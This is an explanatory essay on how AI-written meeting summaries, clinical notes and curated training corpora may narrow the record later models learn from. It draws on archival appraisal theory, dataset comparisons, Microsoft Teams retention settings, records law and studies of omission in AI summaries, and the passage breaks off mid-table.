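# How AI-curated records of the present may distort what future models learn about humanity

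## Records, archives and training corpora

A record is information fixed in a lasting form and kept as evidence of something that happened or was said. Historians learn about the dead from records, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, learn about people in a similar way from text that people left behind. In recent years these systems have also begun to write records, such as meeting minutes, doctors' notes, summaries and web pages, and developers use them to select and reword the text on which later models train. An AI-curated record is one that an AI system wrote, summarised, selected or rewrote, in whole or in part. A model that learns from many such records may miss a good deal about human life that earlier systems removed. Archivists have argued about a version of this problem for roughly a century, because they too decide what later readers can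 know.

### One meeting, from microphone to model

A hypothetical town of nine thousand people holds a public meeting about closing a footbridge. The meeting lasts two hours and forty minutes, and fourteen residents speak. One of them, a retired roofer with a strong local dialect, explains at length that his wife crosses the bridge three times a week for dialysis. Somebody at the back shouts that the council made up its mind in March. The council votes five to two for closure.

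An assistant in the meeting software transcribes the audio and writes a six-hundred-word summary, which reduces the comments of the roofer, the heckler and several others to one sentence, "residents expressed concerns about access." The clerk skims the summary, sees nothing wrong and posts it on the town's website. Yeo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the future(s) of archival theory and practice*, a lecture to an audience in Warsaw, noted that AI tools can now write the minutes of online meetings and that human checking is "entirely optional". The town deletes the audio after ninety days under its retention rule, which is a law, policy or software setting that fixes how long it keeps a record.

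Some weeks after the meeting, Common Crawl, a non-profit that maintains a public archive of web pages, copies the town's page about the footbridge. A company that wants to build a language model downloads the archive and runs it through quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that automatically select documents. The footbridge page passes, and its six hundred words go into the training corpus, the collection of text from which the model learns. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict this text piece by piece. Two years later, the town buys a newer assistant that runs on this model, and the assistant summarises the next meeting.

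Omission, rewriting and recursion can each distort the record along this route. Omission occurs when the dialysis trips never reach the corpus, whether because the microphone missed them, the assistant skipped them or a filter removed the page. Rewriting changes what does reach it, as when the summary turns the roofer's complaint into a "concern" in standard administrative English. Recursion occurs when one model's text becomes training material for another, so that a habit of summarising acts again on material it has already shaped.

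Errors in a summary should be distinguished from recursion because the two call for different evidence. Anyone who still has the audio can compare it with the summary and count what is missing and what has changed. To observe recursion, a researcher has to follow several rounds of training, and outside the laboratory hardly anyone has access to the meeting, the corpus, the model that wrote the summary and the model later trained on it.

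Collecting more of the same data also does not repair omissions. If ten thousand towns post summaries and delete their audio, a corpus with all ten thousand pages still has few or no roofers in it. This is selection bias, a systematic difference between what people kept and what existed.

People omitted and rewrote records before AI existed. *What is Past is Prologue*, Cook's history of archival thought, cites the historian Gerda Lerner on the exclusion of women from archives since the Middle Ages. It also mentions that First World War archives were altered to make Field Marshal Haig look less responsible for the slaughter on the Western Front. Historians who copy earlier historians are a looser precedent for recursion. In the footbridge case, AI mostly adds scale and sameness. A handful of products may summarise the meetings of a great many towns, where each town used to have its own clerk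 with their own blind spots.

### Who should choose

Appraisal is the archivist's judgement of which records are worth keeping. For a long time, archivists treated it as barely respectable. The Dutch manual of 1898, which set down the profession's rules, dealt with how to arrange records and covered selection only briefly. Then the volume of paper made selection unavoidable, and archivists have since argued over who should do it and by what standard.

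Hilary Jenkinson, who joined the Public Record Office in London in 1906 and worked mainly on medieval and early state papers, held that archivists should not choose which records to keep. As Cook explains his reasoning, records are good evidence because an administration produces them as a by-product of its work, without thinking of posterity. An archivist who discards some on personal judgement, or saves others because scholars may want them, spoils that evidence. But the First World War had left enormous quantities of paper, and some of it had to be thrown away. Jenkinson left the choice to the office that had made the records, with the administrator as "sole agent" of selection and destruction. He recognised that administrators might destroy too much or too little, or start writing with history in mind, but he had no remedy.

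Cook presses the obvious objection, that the rule leaves evidence in the hands of the people it might embarrass, and gives Richard Nixon and the Soviet state as examples. Jenkinson's trust makes more sense given that he had in mind the educated, disinterested civil servants of prewar Britain.

American archivists had to choose which records to keep because there were so many. When the National Archives in Washington opened in 1934, it inherited about a million metres of federal records, and by 1943 the total was growing by six hundred thousand metres a year. Theodore Schellenberg, who worked there, argued that archivists should make the selection and gave them criteria for it. *Archives and Records Management Resources* (Schellenberg, 1956) separates a record's primary value, its use to the agency that made it, from its secondary value, its later use to everybody else. Secondary value can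 be evidential, which depends on what the record shows about how the agency was organised and how it worked, or informational, which depends on what it contains about the persons, things and events the agency dealt with. In the town, the agenda, the public notice and the tally of votes have evidential value, while the roofer's account of who crosses the bridge, and why, has informational value. The term "evidential" is misleading, as Schellenberg admitted, because it suggests Jenkinson's concern with whether a document can be trusted as evidence, when Schellenberg meant the importance of what the document is evidence of.

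In practice, the informational half of this scheme depended on what historians wanted. Schellenberg expected archivists to use their own training as historians and to consult specialists, and the next generation of American archivists made scholarly demand the main test. Gerald Ham, an American archivist, complained that this turned the archivist into a weathervane for historiography. His complaint is fair, because few academic historians in 1956 were asking for the sort of records that a historian of disability would now want, and an archivist who followed demand would have destroyed them in good conscience.

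Hans Booms, a German federal archivist, wanted a standard for choosing which records to keep that did not depend on guessing what later scholars would ask. In *Society and the Formation of a Documentary Heritage* (1972), he argued that archivists should rank events by the importance their contemporaries gave them, since values borrowed from the present may soon look inadequate and a decision to destroy cannot be reversed. Archivists would study the published opinion of a period of five or ten years, twenty at most, and correct for the exaggerations of the day. They would then draw up a documentation plan ranking what had mattered, and look for the records that documented it in the fewest pages. An advisory council of people from different walks of life should discuss the plan. The archivists should write it down, publish it if they could, and in any case put it in the archives, so that later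 historians could criticise it like any other source.

Booms claimed that this would limit the archivist's subjectivity and make it visible, but not that it would make appraisal objective. He added the condition that public opinion must be free to develop, which was somewhat pointed in 1972, since much of the article is a polemic against East German archival doctrine. But even a free press is a poor sample of a society, and a plan like this makes people look unimportant if they neither write to newspapers nor appear in them.

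Cook's answer, macroappraisal, tries to avoid the problem by starting from the institution that creates the records rather than from opinion or the records' content. Archivists first study what the institution is for, how it carries out its functions and where it interacts with the public, then judge the records by their place in that structure. A citation in the glossary of the Society of American Archivists describes the aim as reflecting society's values through an analysis of how citizens and the state interact. The National Archives of Canada adopted the method in 1991. Its successor, Library and Archives Canada, still draws on it and puts the context of a record's creation ahead of its content, according to the institution's *A brief history of the LAC macroappraisal methodology for government records*. By 1991, on Cook's account, Booms also recommended the analysis of functions as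 the best indirect way to learn what a society cares about, though he had rejected it as a basis for value in 1972.

Macroappraisal is based on the assumption, which Cook states openly, that record-making institutions and the citizens who deal with them indirectly represent the workings of society as a whole. The assumption does not hold for people who avoid the state or whom the state ignores.

The four positions disagree about whether to keep the footbridge audio. Under Jenkinson's rule the clerk decides, and a clerk who already has a summary and has to pay for storage will probably delete the recording. An archivist following Schellenberg would keep the minutes as evidence of how the council works, then ask whether the testimony has research value, which is doubtful for one small bridge. Booms would ask whether the town was talking about the bridge that year. The macroappraiser has perhaps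 the strongest reason to keep the recording, because a public hearing is one of the few places where residents argue with their government face to face, and the minutes omit most of the detail of those arguments.

In the story, a default setting fixed the ninety days and the assistant determined what went into the summary, so none of these people made the choice. This arrangement is closest to Jenkinson's, because selection stays with the office that made the record, but it lacks the conscientious official he relied on.

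Some archivists now doubt that appraisal is worth defending. Yeo argues that decisions about what to keep are always flawed, and that archives can avoid many of the flaws by using digital storage to keep much more, with AI to help people search it. Van der Werf and van der Werf (2022) go further in *Will archivists use AI to enhance or to dumb down our societal memory?* and recommend saving whole computer systems with their logs, so that later generations can build their own histories from them. The usual objections concern privacy and data protection law, cost, and the energy storage uses. Schellenberg's objection that scholars cannot find their way through too many records was a good one in 1956, but it is much weaker now that machines can read them.

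The same two articles express caution about letting AI choose which records to keep. Schellenberg thought that no technique could "reduce the work of deciding upon values to a mechanical operation". *Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes experiments on two email collections in which classifiers learned to reproduce experts' decisions about which messages had business value. This only slightly weakens Schellenberg's prediction, because business value is close to what he called primary value, which is the easy part to judge, and a classifier that copies experts' skill also copies their biases. Van der Werf and van der Werf add that a program which judges a message by its text may have no information about who sent it to whom, and without that even an expert struggles to say what the message meant.

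### Silences, and where they enter

Archivists use the term "archival silence" for a gap in the record that limits what people can later know, whether it arose by chance, neglect, exclusion or choice. *Silencing the Past* (1995), by the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot, is largely about how historians have treated the Haitian Revolution. Trouillot argued that silences enter at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble sources into archives, when they retrieve material from archives to make narratives, and when they decide in retrospect what was significant.

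One of the book's examples is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born colonel who fought the French and refused to submit to the rebel general Henry Christophe. Christophe had him killed, later became king and built a palace called Sans Souci. Most writers who wondered about the name traced it to Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam. People can be left out of history even when sources about them survive. In the colonel's case, the evidence was thin, and those who later told the story had little use for it.

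In the town, the making of sources begins with who is in the room, which leaves out residents on the night shift. It continues with what the microphone picks up and ends with the assistant's summary. Cook (2011) says in *The Archive(s) Is a Foreign Country* that historians who write about "the archive" tend to concentrate on how somebody first created a document, while archivists concentrate on what happened to it afterwards. The summary is part of that first creation. The clerk's posting, the deletion of the audio, Common Crawl's copy and the company's filters all come afterwards and correspond to the making of archives.

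A model produces a narrative when somebody asks it about the bridge. A student working on a local history project asks and gets two fluent paragraphs in which the council closed the bridge after a consultation where residents raised concerns. The model generates this account from patterns it learned in pretraining, perhaps with a web search that finds the same summary, rather than researching the closure as a historian would. People judge the event's significance when they act on accounts like this one. The town's centenary booklet gives the bridge half a line, the booklet goes online, and the next round of models learns that the closure was a minor affair.

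Trouillot meant the four moments as tools for thinking and warned that real histories do not pass through them in order. AI summaries are an example, because they judge what is significant while the source is still being made. The assistant makes such a judgement when it gives the vote a paragraph and leaves out the dialysis trips. Historians used to do this decades later, with other sources at hand and colleagues to contradict them. If the audio is then lost, the assistant's judgement is very hard to revisit.

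### Training corpora as informal archives

In 2020, Jo and Gebru urged machine-learning researchers to learn from how archives collect. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) go further in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, arguing that building a training corpus is itself archival work, although engineers have mostly treated it as engineering. They describe pretraining datasets as informal archives, mixed collections of cultural material through which other people get access to knowledge. Whoever assembles one has to select material, describe it and control access to it, as an archivist does. Somebody also has to judge what is worth including, which is appraisal even if the builders call it cleaning.

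A dataset can have effects apart from any one model. A named dataset described in a paper acquires authority, and others reuse it for purposes its makers never considered. For example, academic researchers built BookCorpus to train a model that compared sentences. Google later used it to pretrain BERT, an influential language model, and the developers of several successors did the same. Critics then found problematic content and probable copyright violations in it. Its makers no longer distribute it, but copies still circulate. Datasets can also preserve things by accident. C4, a popular corpus, derives from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, which people have copied so often that it is unlikely to vanish, even if the original pages do.

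Desai and colleagues compare four datasets to show how much the judgements vary. The last row gives the position in April 2024.

| | WebText | The Pile | ROOTS | Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Researchers at OpenAI | A grassroots group, later the non-profit EleutherAI | BigScience, a workshop of over 1,000 researchers from 60 countries | The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit |
| Languages | English | English | 59 | English |
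| Size in terabytes | 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Test of quality | A link from Reddit with at least 3 "karma" (users' votes) | An off-the-shelf tool for the Common Crawl part, no filter for the rest | Rules against repetition, search-engine spam and page code | Rules, some of them from earlier datasets |
| Toxic language | A block list | Mostly documentation, little removal | Removal of documents with a high share of flagged terms | Classifiers and rules for each source |
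| Private information | Nothing in public documents | No specific steps; builders stressed that all the data were public | Removal of duplicates, email addresses, social media handles and IP addresses | Much the same, plus phone numbers and an offer to take removal requests |
| Documentation | A list of the most frequent web domains | Some detail on each part, some code | A detailed paper and a public search tool | A detailed paper and the code |
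| Status | Never public; others rebuilt it as OpenWebText | Offline after a copyright notice, still in wide use | Large parts open to download, the whole on request | Open to download after authentication |

The row on quality deserves the most attention. OpenAI needed an easy way to tell whether a page was worth including in WebText, and it used the votes of Reddit users. The choice was understandable, but it made those users, without their knowledge, the appraisers of a corpus that trained GPT-2. The footbridge page would almost certainly have been excluded, as would nearly every other municipal web page in the country. The choice also shaped later corpora, because other developers rebuilt WebText as OpenWebText, which The Pile then included. An archivist would at least have left a note in the file explaining the criterion.

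The other datasets would have treated the page differently. It might have entered The Pile or Dolma through Common Crawl if it had passed their filters, but such filters have biases, including one against text from poorer and more rural areas. ROOTS comes closest to what Booms had in mind, since the large group that built it debated their values openly and documented their decisions. It is also the only one of the four that covers more than one language.

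Desai and colleagues make a conceptual argument. They cite audits that found particular filters remove particular groups' language, but those audits did not measure how the exclusions affect a finished model or the people who rely on it. The researchers themselves say that dataset builders have little empirical evidence to go on. All four datasets are also old by the standards of late 2026, and they can be compared only because their builders published something about them. According to the article, most pretraining datasets come with little explanation of how or why their builders made the choices they did.

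### Where the comparison breaks down

Archivists and corpus builders select records for different purposes. Schellenberg thought that an archive should keep evidence of how a government worked even if no one had, or could foresee, a use for it. A builder judges text by whether it improves a model's performance on later tasks. By that standard the roofer's testimony is worth almost nothing, since one more meeting transcript will not change a benchmark score, and a builder who drops it has made no mistake. Archivists who neglect the powerless fail at a duty they profess, but most builders have never professed it. This limits how far one can criticise builders by archival standards without first arguing that they should take on the duty.

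The next difference is context, which is probably the most important one for the study of AI-curated records. Archivists organise records around provenance, the documented origin of a record and what people have done to it since. Their oldest rules are to keep each creator's papers separate and in their original order, so that a reader can see who wrote a document, in what office and in the course of what business. Most pretraining datasets, as Desai and colleagues point out, carry little or no metadata of this kind. By the time the footbridge page reaches the model, it may be bare text, with nothing to show that it summarises a longer event or that a machine wrote it. A student who asks a chatbot about the bridge can't check the surrounding records, as a historian with doubts about an archived document could.

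Dataset builders also don't set out to preserve anything. A dataset may hold the last copy of a deleted web page, but only as text, without images or layout. Desai and colleagues say a dataset cannot replace a proper web archive. Owners can also withdraw a dataset, as happened with The Pile.

The comparison is too hard on the builders in one respect. When an archivist rejects a record, somebody usually destroys it, which is why Booms worried so much about the standard. When a company filters out the footbridge page, the page stays on the town's website and in Common Crawl's archive, where another developer with other filters, or the same company a year later, can still collect it. Models trained in the meantime will lack the page, which may matter a great deal to their users, but the decision can be revisited as long as a copy survives. Developers can't go back for the audio, because the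 town deleted it on the ninetieth day under a setting that the clerk may never have looked at.

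## When the AI summary is kept and the original is not

The footbridge example is invented, but settings like the one that deleted its audio are common. In Microsoft Teams, a widely used program for video meetings, recordings and transcripts expire after 120 days unless an administrator picks another period, according to Microsoft. Expired files go to a recycle bin, where they normally stay for another 93 days on work and school accounts. After that, nobody can recover them. Some organisations set shorter expiry periods. Microsoft's *Empowering employees after the call* (2023) gives 90 days as the default for the company's own staff. The University of Manchester cut its period from 60 days to 30 in July 2026, as it told staff in *Copilot chats and Teams meeting recaps to expire after 30 days* (2026).

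### From the meeting to the recycle bin

Suppose the town had held its meeting in Teams with the AI features on. The software would record the audio, transcribe it and summarize the transcript. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, two hours and forty minutes of talk comes to about 24,000 words, so the 600-word summary is a fortieth as long as the transcript. At first all three records exist, and a resident who thinks the summary is wrong can ask somebody to check it against the recording or transcript.

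The summary is more likely than the transcript to outlast its expiry date because it is easier to circulate. The clerk can paste six hundred words into an email, attach them to the next agenda or post them on the website, but hardly anyone would do that with 24,000. Expiry dates apply to the files in Microsoft's storage, not to copies people have made elsewhere. At Manchester, the AI summary expires together with the recording and the transcript, and the university wants a written, human-reviewed record of every formal meeting. But if a member of staff emailed the summary to colleagues in the first week, that email will still be there on day 31, when the recording and transcript have gone.

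Microsoft also describes a control, on by default, that lets organisers manually and permanently delete a meeting's recording, transcript, AI summary and notes. In its first release, the control does not delete custom summaries or the "audio recap", a podcast-like digest, so an organiser who means to erase a meeting may leave an AI-generated account of it behind.

Some originals outlast their expiry date because the organisation has a retention policy. The system copies the expired recording to a library where, according to Microsoft, only administrators can find it. Administrators can also use another tool to delete these files despite the policy. Microsoft's typical example is clearing old recordings and transcripts made for AI recaps, which it says "have little business value after 1-3 months". That is probably true, but it is a judgement about what Schellenberg called primary value, and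 doesn't cover what people outside the business might later want to know.

### Two changes to Teams

Until autumn 2026, Teams users had to save a transcript of a meeting to get an AI summary afterwards. In June, Microsoft's instructions for administrators still listed transcription as a requirement for "intelligent recap", its name for the summary and related features. People who did not want a transcript could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in a mode that worked only during the meeting. This mode relied on temporary speech-to-text data, and Microsoft notes that users could not access Copilot or its history afterwards. A meeting therefore left either both a transcript and a summary or neither.

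The AI assistant in Microsoft Teams can now summarise a live meeting without saving a transcript or recording. Microsoft (2026) announced this feature, "recap without saving transcript", in April for organisations whose policies limit or forbid keeping transcripts and recordings. The company first planned a general release in July, then postponed it. Its roadmap, as updated on 4 November 2026, lists the feature as launched, with general availability in October. The summary is kept in the organiser's own file storage for 120 days by default, and the organiser can delete it sooner. Attendees can read it only if they have a paid Copilot licence. Once such a meeting ends, the summary is the only machine-made account of it, and anyone who disputes it has only their memory and perhaps some handwritten notes.

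The other feature, "meeting memory", is still in development. Microsoft (2026) says it will let the assistant answer questions about a meeting after the transcript has expired, or where nobody saved one. According to the schedule Microsoft updated on 30 October 2026, administrators will get controls for the feature during January 2027, and the software will start generating meeting memory files about four weeks later. It will generate them by default for meetings with intelligent recap turned on, except encrypted meetings and those with restrictions on copying or forwarding. The files last five years, about fifteen times as long as a transcript, unless an administrator changes the period. They are entirely AI-generated and contain no transcript text, and users can neither open nor edit them.

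Microsoft presents the absence of raw content as a privacy protection, and to a degree it is one. The assistant answers only people who had access to the meeting. But a user who doubts an answer cannot check it against the original, because the citations lead to the recap or the meeting invitation. If the recap expired after four months, the invitation presumably shows little more than that the meeting took place.

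Neither notice mentions training models on these files. In the footbridge story, the text reaches a training corpus through the town's website, so what the corpus receives depends on which version the clerk still has available to post.

### The National Archives memorandum

Software settings are subject to records law, which for US federal agencies is the Federal Records Act. On 21 August, the US National Archives explained how the Act applies to AI in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026). The guidance starts from the principle that whether AI material becomes a federal record depends on what the agency does with it afterwards, not on the use of an AI platform in itself.

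An official applying the guidance would first ask whether the agency made or received the information in the course of public business. Text that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic passively stores on its own platform may fail this test, because the agency has not necessarily "received" it until someone captures it in an agency system and uses it officially.

The official would then ask whether the agency has preserved the information, or should, as evidence of its activities or for the informational value of the data. These grounds are close to Schellenberg's two kinds of secondary value. As guidance, the National Archives lists circumstances that count in favour of preservation: the agency used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, integrated it into its systems, controlled it, or must keep it for business or legal reasons.

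| Material | Likely a federal record if staff… | Likely not a record if staff… |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | save them in an agency system and circulate them or put them to official use | type them for early research and never capture, share or use them |
| Outputs | save them in an agency system and use them for official business | never act on them |
| Audit trails (logs of prompts and results) | capture them and use them officially, for instance in an investigation | leave them in the AI system or keep them only to jog their own memory |
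| Meeting summaries | circulate them or adopt them as the official record | keep them as private notes |

If the material is a record, the agency may destroy it only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Many AI records will fall into categories that are kept only briefly. An agency can destroy a transitory record, which it needs for only a short time (generally less than 180 days), when that need ends. It can destroy an intermediary record, which exists to create a later record, once the later record exists. Other AI records follow the schedule for their document type, so an agency must keep an AI-written report as long as any other report. Training data is an exception. Copies of agency records used to train AI are likely records too, but the general schedules do not yet cover data kept solely for training, so an agency needs its own schedule before it can delete them.

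Ramzanali and Mullins object in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (2026) that agencies which fail to create records of their dealings with AI insulate their decisions from oversight. The memorandum makes this possible because so much depends on whether staff capture and circulate the material. An official who asks a chatbot what to do, reads the answer and closes the window may leave no record, though relying on the answer in a decision counts in favour of keeping it. But rough notes that nobody else sees have long been exempt, and nobody would want an archive of every idle query. The harder problem is that each agency is primarily responsible for deciding what is a record, as under Jenkinson's rule.

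The memorandum does not cover the president's own records. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of the president's chatbot use.

### Whether minutes allow an agency to destroy the recording

The National Archives' list of likely records includes meeting summaries but not the recordings and transcripts behind them. An agency may discard some of these under the schedule for short-lived records, *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023). The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) counts a meeting recording as an intermediary record if it has been fully transcribed, or if it was made explicitly for writing detailed minutes and the minutes now exist. Interviews and interrogations do not count as meetings for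 this purpose.

An agency may delete an intermediary record only if the record has no purpose except to create a later record and the agency does not need it as evidence of decision-making. Even then, the agency must keep it until the later record exists or the business need ends, whichever is later. The National Archives' August memorandum gives a shorter version that omits the condition about decision-making and the words "whichever is later". An official who reads only the memorandum could easily delete a record too soon.

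It is unclear how this rule applies to AI summaries. The schedule does not define "detailed", and most people would hesitate to use that word for a six-hundred-word account of a hearing that lasted nearly three hours. A team that switched on recording so that Copilot could answer questions did not record explicitly to produce minutes. Transcripts are not among the schedule's examples, though one made purely as raw material for minutes seems to fit the general definition. If so, an agency could transcribe a meeting and destroy the audio, then have the transcript summarised and destroy the transcript. Each step looks permissible on its own, but together they leave only the summary. An archivist could reply that the schedule also excludes early versions with comments that show how a decision came about and are missing from the final record, which describes much of what people say in meetings.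 But that exclusion only helps if someone reads both texts before the deletion date.

The rule on recordings is older than AI notetakers. It was already in *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2017), when the person who wrote the minutes had normally attended the meeting or listened to the tape. Under that version, agencies were to destroy the source upon "verification of successful creation" of the final document. The 2023 version requires only "creation or update". The earlier wording may have meant only checking that the file had saved properly, but it at least required a check before deletion.

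None of this binds a town, which follows state and local rules that can give audio recordings more protection. The City of Portland's *Meeting Records, Board, Commission, and Committee* (2014) requires recordings of the city's public bodies to be kept for one year after the minutes are approved, subject to review by the city's archivists before destruction. If there are no written minutes, the recording is the official record.

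### Australia and New Zealand

Australian federal agencies start from the opposite presumption. Under the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, all AI-generated content that an agency creates or receives is a Commonwealth record, so the agency has to decide only how long to keep it. In practice, the two countries treat records of ordinary meetings fairly similarly. An Australian agency may dispose of Copilot's draft transcript of a routine, low-level meeting once it has accepted the formal minutes and saved them in its records system. If the matter is significant or sensitive, or officials relied on the AI output in a decision, the output may count as a major draft, which the agency must keep, possibly with the prompts.

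The Australian archive also says that when an agency accepts AI text as final without review, it should mark the record as AI-generated, and mark an unreviewed transcript as unconfirmed too. The archive expects agencies to skip review more often as AI outputs improve. The State Records Office of Western Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Record Keeping* (2026) tries to prevent this by advising state bodies not to circulate automated notes as minutes until a person has checked them. Its reasons are that AI lacks a human notetaker's understanding of the organisation and may make mistakes when several people talk at once.

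The New Zealand Government's *Public information and AI* gives the example of a team that uses AI to summarise internal meetings from audio. The team may need to keep the summary if people rely on it, any edits staff made, and a brief note of which tool produced it, but the audio is not listed. Agencies must still consult Archives New Zealand about disposal, so the omission is not permission to delete the audio. But it suggests how readily a public body comes to think of the summary, rather than the audio, as the record.

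### The case for deletion

Organisations have sound reasons for many of their deletions. The footbridge summary left out medical information about a woman who was not at the meeting and may never have agreed to its disclosure. If the town had posted the full transcript, her dialysis schedule could have ended up in Common Crawl and then in a training corpus. She might well prefer the summary's wording, "concerns about access". Manchester gives a similar reason, that verbatim recordings contain informal exchanges and personal details the university does not need.

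Lawyers worry about recordings for another reason. *All those AI notetakers?*, a New York Times article that Malaysia's The Star reprinted in 2026, quotes Jeffrey Gifford, a San Antonio corporate lawyer who removes AI notetakers before meetings begin. In a lawsuit, the other side can demand relevant documents, including transcripts that record jokes, exaggerations and remarks the speaker corrected a moment later. If an executive says that an acquisition will let the company "dominate" a market, that remark may be quoted in an antitrust case.

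Sharing a conversation with a notetaker's vendor may also end the confidentiality of legal advice. Courts had not ruled on that directly. In February 2026 a New York judge held that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude, while a Detroit judge refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over her ChatGPT transcripts. The New York City Bar Association had urged lawyers in 2025 to consider whether recording was tactically wise.

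Keeping a summary without a transcript removes much of the verbatim material, but it makes mistakes harder to settle. The article gives the example of a transcript that reads "doesn't matter" where the speaker said "does matter". Someone can resolve this in a minute by checking the audio, but the parties may argue for years if it has been deleted. The risk of error is therefore a reason to keep the audio at least until a person has checked the text, even if an organisation plans to delete it soon after.

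Saving storage is a good reason to delete video but a weak one to delete text. Practical 365's *Best Practices for Teams Meeting Recordings Governance* cites Microsoft research in which 95 per cent of recordings had no viewers 60 days or more after the meeting, and 99 per cent had none after 120 days. But 24,000 words of plain text take up roughly 150 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph. As with most of the records Schellenberg's colleagues kept, low use in the first few months is also a poor guide to whether historians will be interested in forty years.

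The strongest objection to this worry is that human minutes have always left out nearly everything. A clerk in 1990 would probably have written that a resident spoke against closure, and there would have been no tape. Minutes were not neutral either. Doug Raymond, another lawyer in the article, wants a board's minutes to have "the emphasis that the board would like". People also use AI notetakers in meetings that nobody would otherwise have recorded, where even a poor summary is better than no record.

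The loss depends on what the summary replaces. If there would otherwise have been no record, the summary adds something. It may be fuller than a clerk's minutes, but no one in the room wrote it, and no one can later ask its author what the roofer meant. It is a clear loss only when it replaces a recording that would otherwise have survived. Retention defaults don't show how often that happens, because offices can change them.

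### One system writing many minutes

A single vendor can change the records of many organisations at once. Microsoft had planned to make Copilot without transcription the default for newly scheduled meetings, but announced on 11 May 2026 that it would not go ahead "at this time". Under the new default, organisations would have had to turn transcription back on if they wanted to question Copilot after a meeting. Some administrators would have done so. Even so, no national archive can change the record-keeping habits of so many offices with one notice.

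The summaries may also become more alike. Suppose twenty towns hold similar hearings, and each clerk has an 80 per cent chance of leaving out a personal story like the roofer's. If the clerks decide independently, the chance that at least one set of minutes includes such a story is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or almost 99 per cent. If one assistant with the same odds makes a single choice for all twenty towns, the chance is 20 per cent. The expected number of surviving stories is four in both cases, but the shared assistant makes it much more likely that the whole region's records have none. A reader comparing towns is then less likely to notice that something is missing.

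Real clerks are less independent than this, since they learn the same conventions and copy last year's minutes. Real assistants also vary with their settings and with what people say. And a shared system is easier to correct than twenty clerks, because if somebody shows that it drops personal testimony, the vendor can fix it for everyone. But that requires originals to compare the summaries with and a vendor willing to investigate.

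A vendor can also replace the model behind an assistant between meetings, and the minutes may not show it. When a town replaces its clerk, the new name usually appears on the minutes, so a historian can allow for a change of style. If a new model makes the minutes of many councils calmer in the same month, a later reader may conclude that the residents became calmer. New Zealand's brief note of the tool would help, especially if it included the version and the date.

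## What AI summaries leave out

Every summary leaves things out, so whether an omission is an error depends on who decides what belonged in the text. In medicine, that is usually the doctor. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the University of California, Davis, of an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Physicians reported whether each draft lacked information they would have included, so an omission didn't count if the doctor would have made it too. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that a transcript only has to be faithful to what people said, whereas deciding what a clinical record can safely omit takes judgement.

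Fabrication, which engineers usually call hallucination, is easier to define. It means that the text contains something the source does not support. Taylor and colleagues keep a separate count of drafts that misuse something people actually said, for example by attributing a doctor's remark to the patient.

Researchers measure omission with recall, the share of the source's points that appear in the summary, and fabrication with precision, the share of the summary's points that the source supports. Suppose a meeting contains 40 distinct points and a summary makes ten, nine of which match points from the meeting. The summary's precision is 90 per cent and its recall is 22.5 per cent. The sentence about the footbridge, "residents expressed concerns about access", has perfect precision, so a developer who checks only for false statements would find no fault with it.

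Neither number measures a change of emphasis, where every statement in the summary is accurate but the tone or proportions differ from the source. One way to detect such a change is to alter a fact that should not matter, such as a patient's gender, and see what else changes in the summary. Another is to count how often a type of content, such as personal experience, appears in the source and in the summary.

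### Omission is more common than fabrication

In August and September 2024, ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, tested a tool that summarises a patient's earlier notes. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed their written comments on 147 summaries. The comments included 71 favourable remarks, 46 reports of missing information and only 5 of fabricated or erroneous information. One summary did not mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant. In one of the errors, the tool described a heart valve problem as moderate when the cardiologist had called it severe. One physician wondered about bias against women after the tool left out a premenstrual disorder for which a patient had changed medication.

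These are counts of remarks by a few doctors, so they do not give an error rate. The tool was also primitive: it ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments), which in one case left room for just two notes. Newer models can handle far more. But the tool had processed the note containing the transplant assessment, so a higher limit might not have kept the assessment in the summary.

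Kahl and colleagues cite other studies with similar findings. In one, 47 per cent of 100 AI-written summaries of emergency visits omitted something clinically relevant. Another, of 450 clinical notes, found an omission rate of 3.45 per cent and a hallucination rate of 1.47 per cent. The omission rates probably differ largely because the teams counted different things. If a summary has one omission, counting by summary gives a rate of 100 per cent, while counting by sentence gives a much lower one.

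At Davis, physicians rated 356 of the AI scribe's drafts. They found omissions in 18 per cent, hallucinations in 11.5 per cent and misused remarks in 9.3 per cent. However, more drafts had a hallucination that could cause serious harm if uncorrected (nine) than an omission that could do so (seven). The less severe omissions are more interesting to a historian. One draft left out a conversation about safety at home and a recommendation of assisted living, from which a historian could learn a good deal about how an old person was living.

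Doctors can correct the software's draft before it enters the record. Across the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied figures, they changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and left 143 notes unchanged. Some of those may have needed no correction.

Both studies probably undercount omissions. A doctor who reads a note falsely saying that a patient has diabetes will often spot the error at once, but to notice an omission the doctor has to remember the conversation or check the older notes. The Davis physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit.

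### How small themes disappear

A gap in one patient's note matters mainly to that patient, but if all summaries leave out the same kinds of detail, anyone who reads many of them, or trains a model on them, can't fill the gaps in one from the others.

Suppose 100 residents comment at a town meeting on a plan to close a bridge. They raise eight themes, and an assistant summarises the five most common. Fifty towns hold similar meetings, with the same themes in the same proportions.

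| Theme | Comments at one meeting | In the summary? | Comments at 50 meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer journeys | 30 | Yes | 1,500 |
| Cost of repairs | 22 | Yes | 1,100 |
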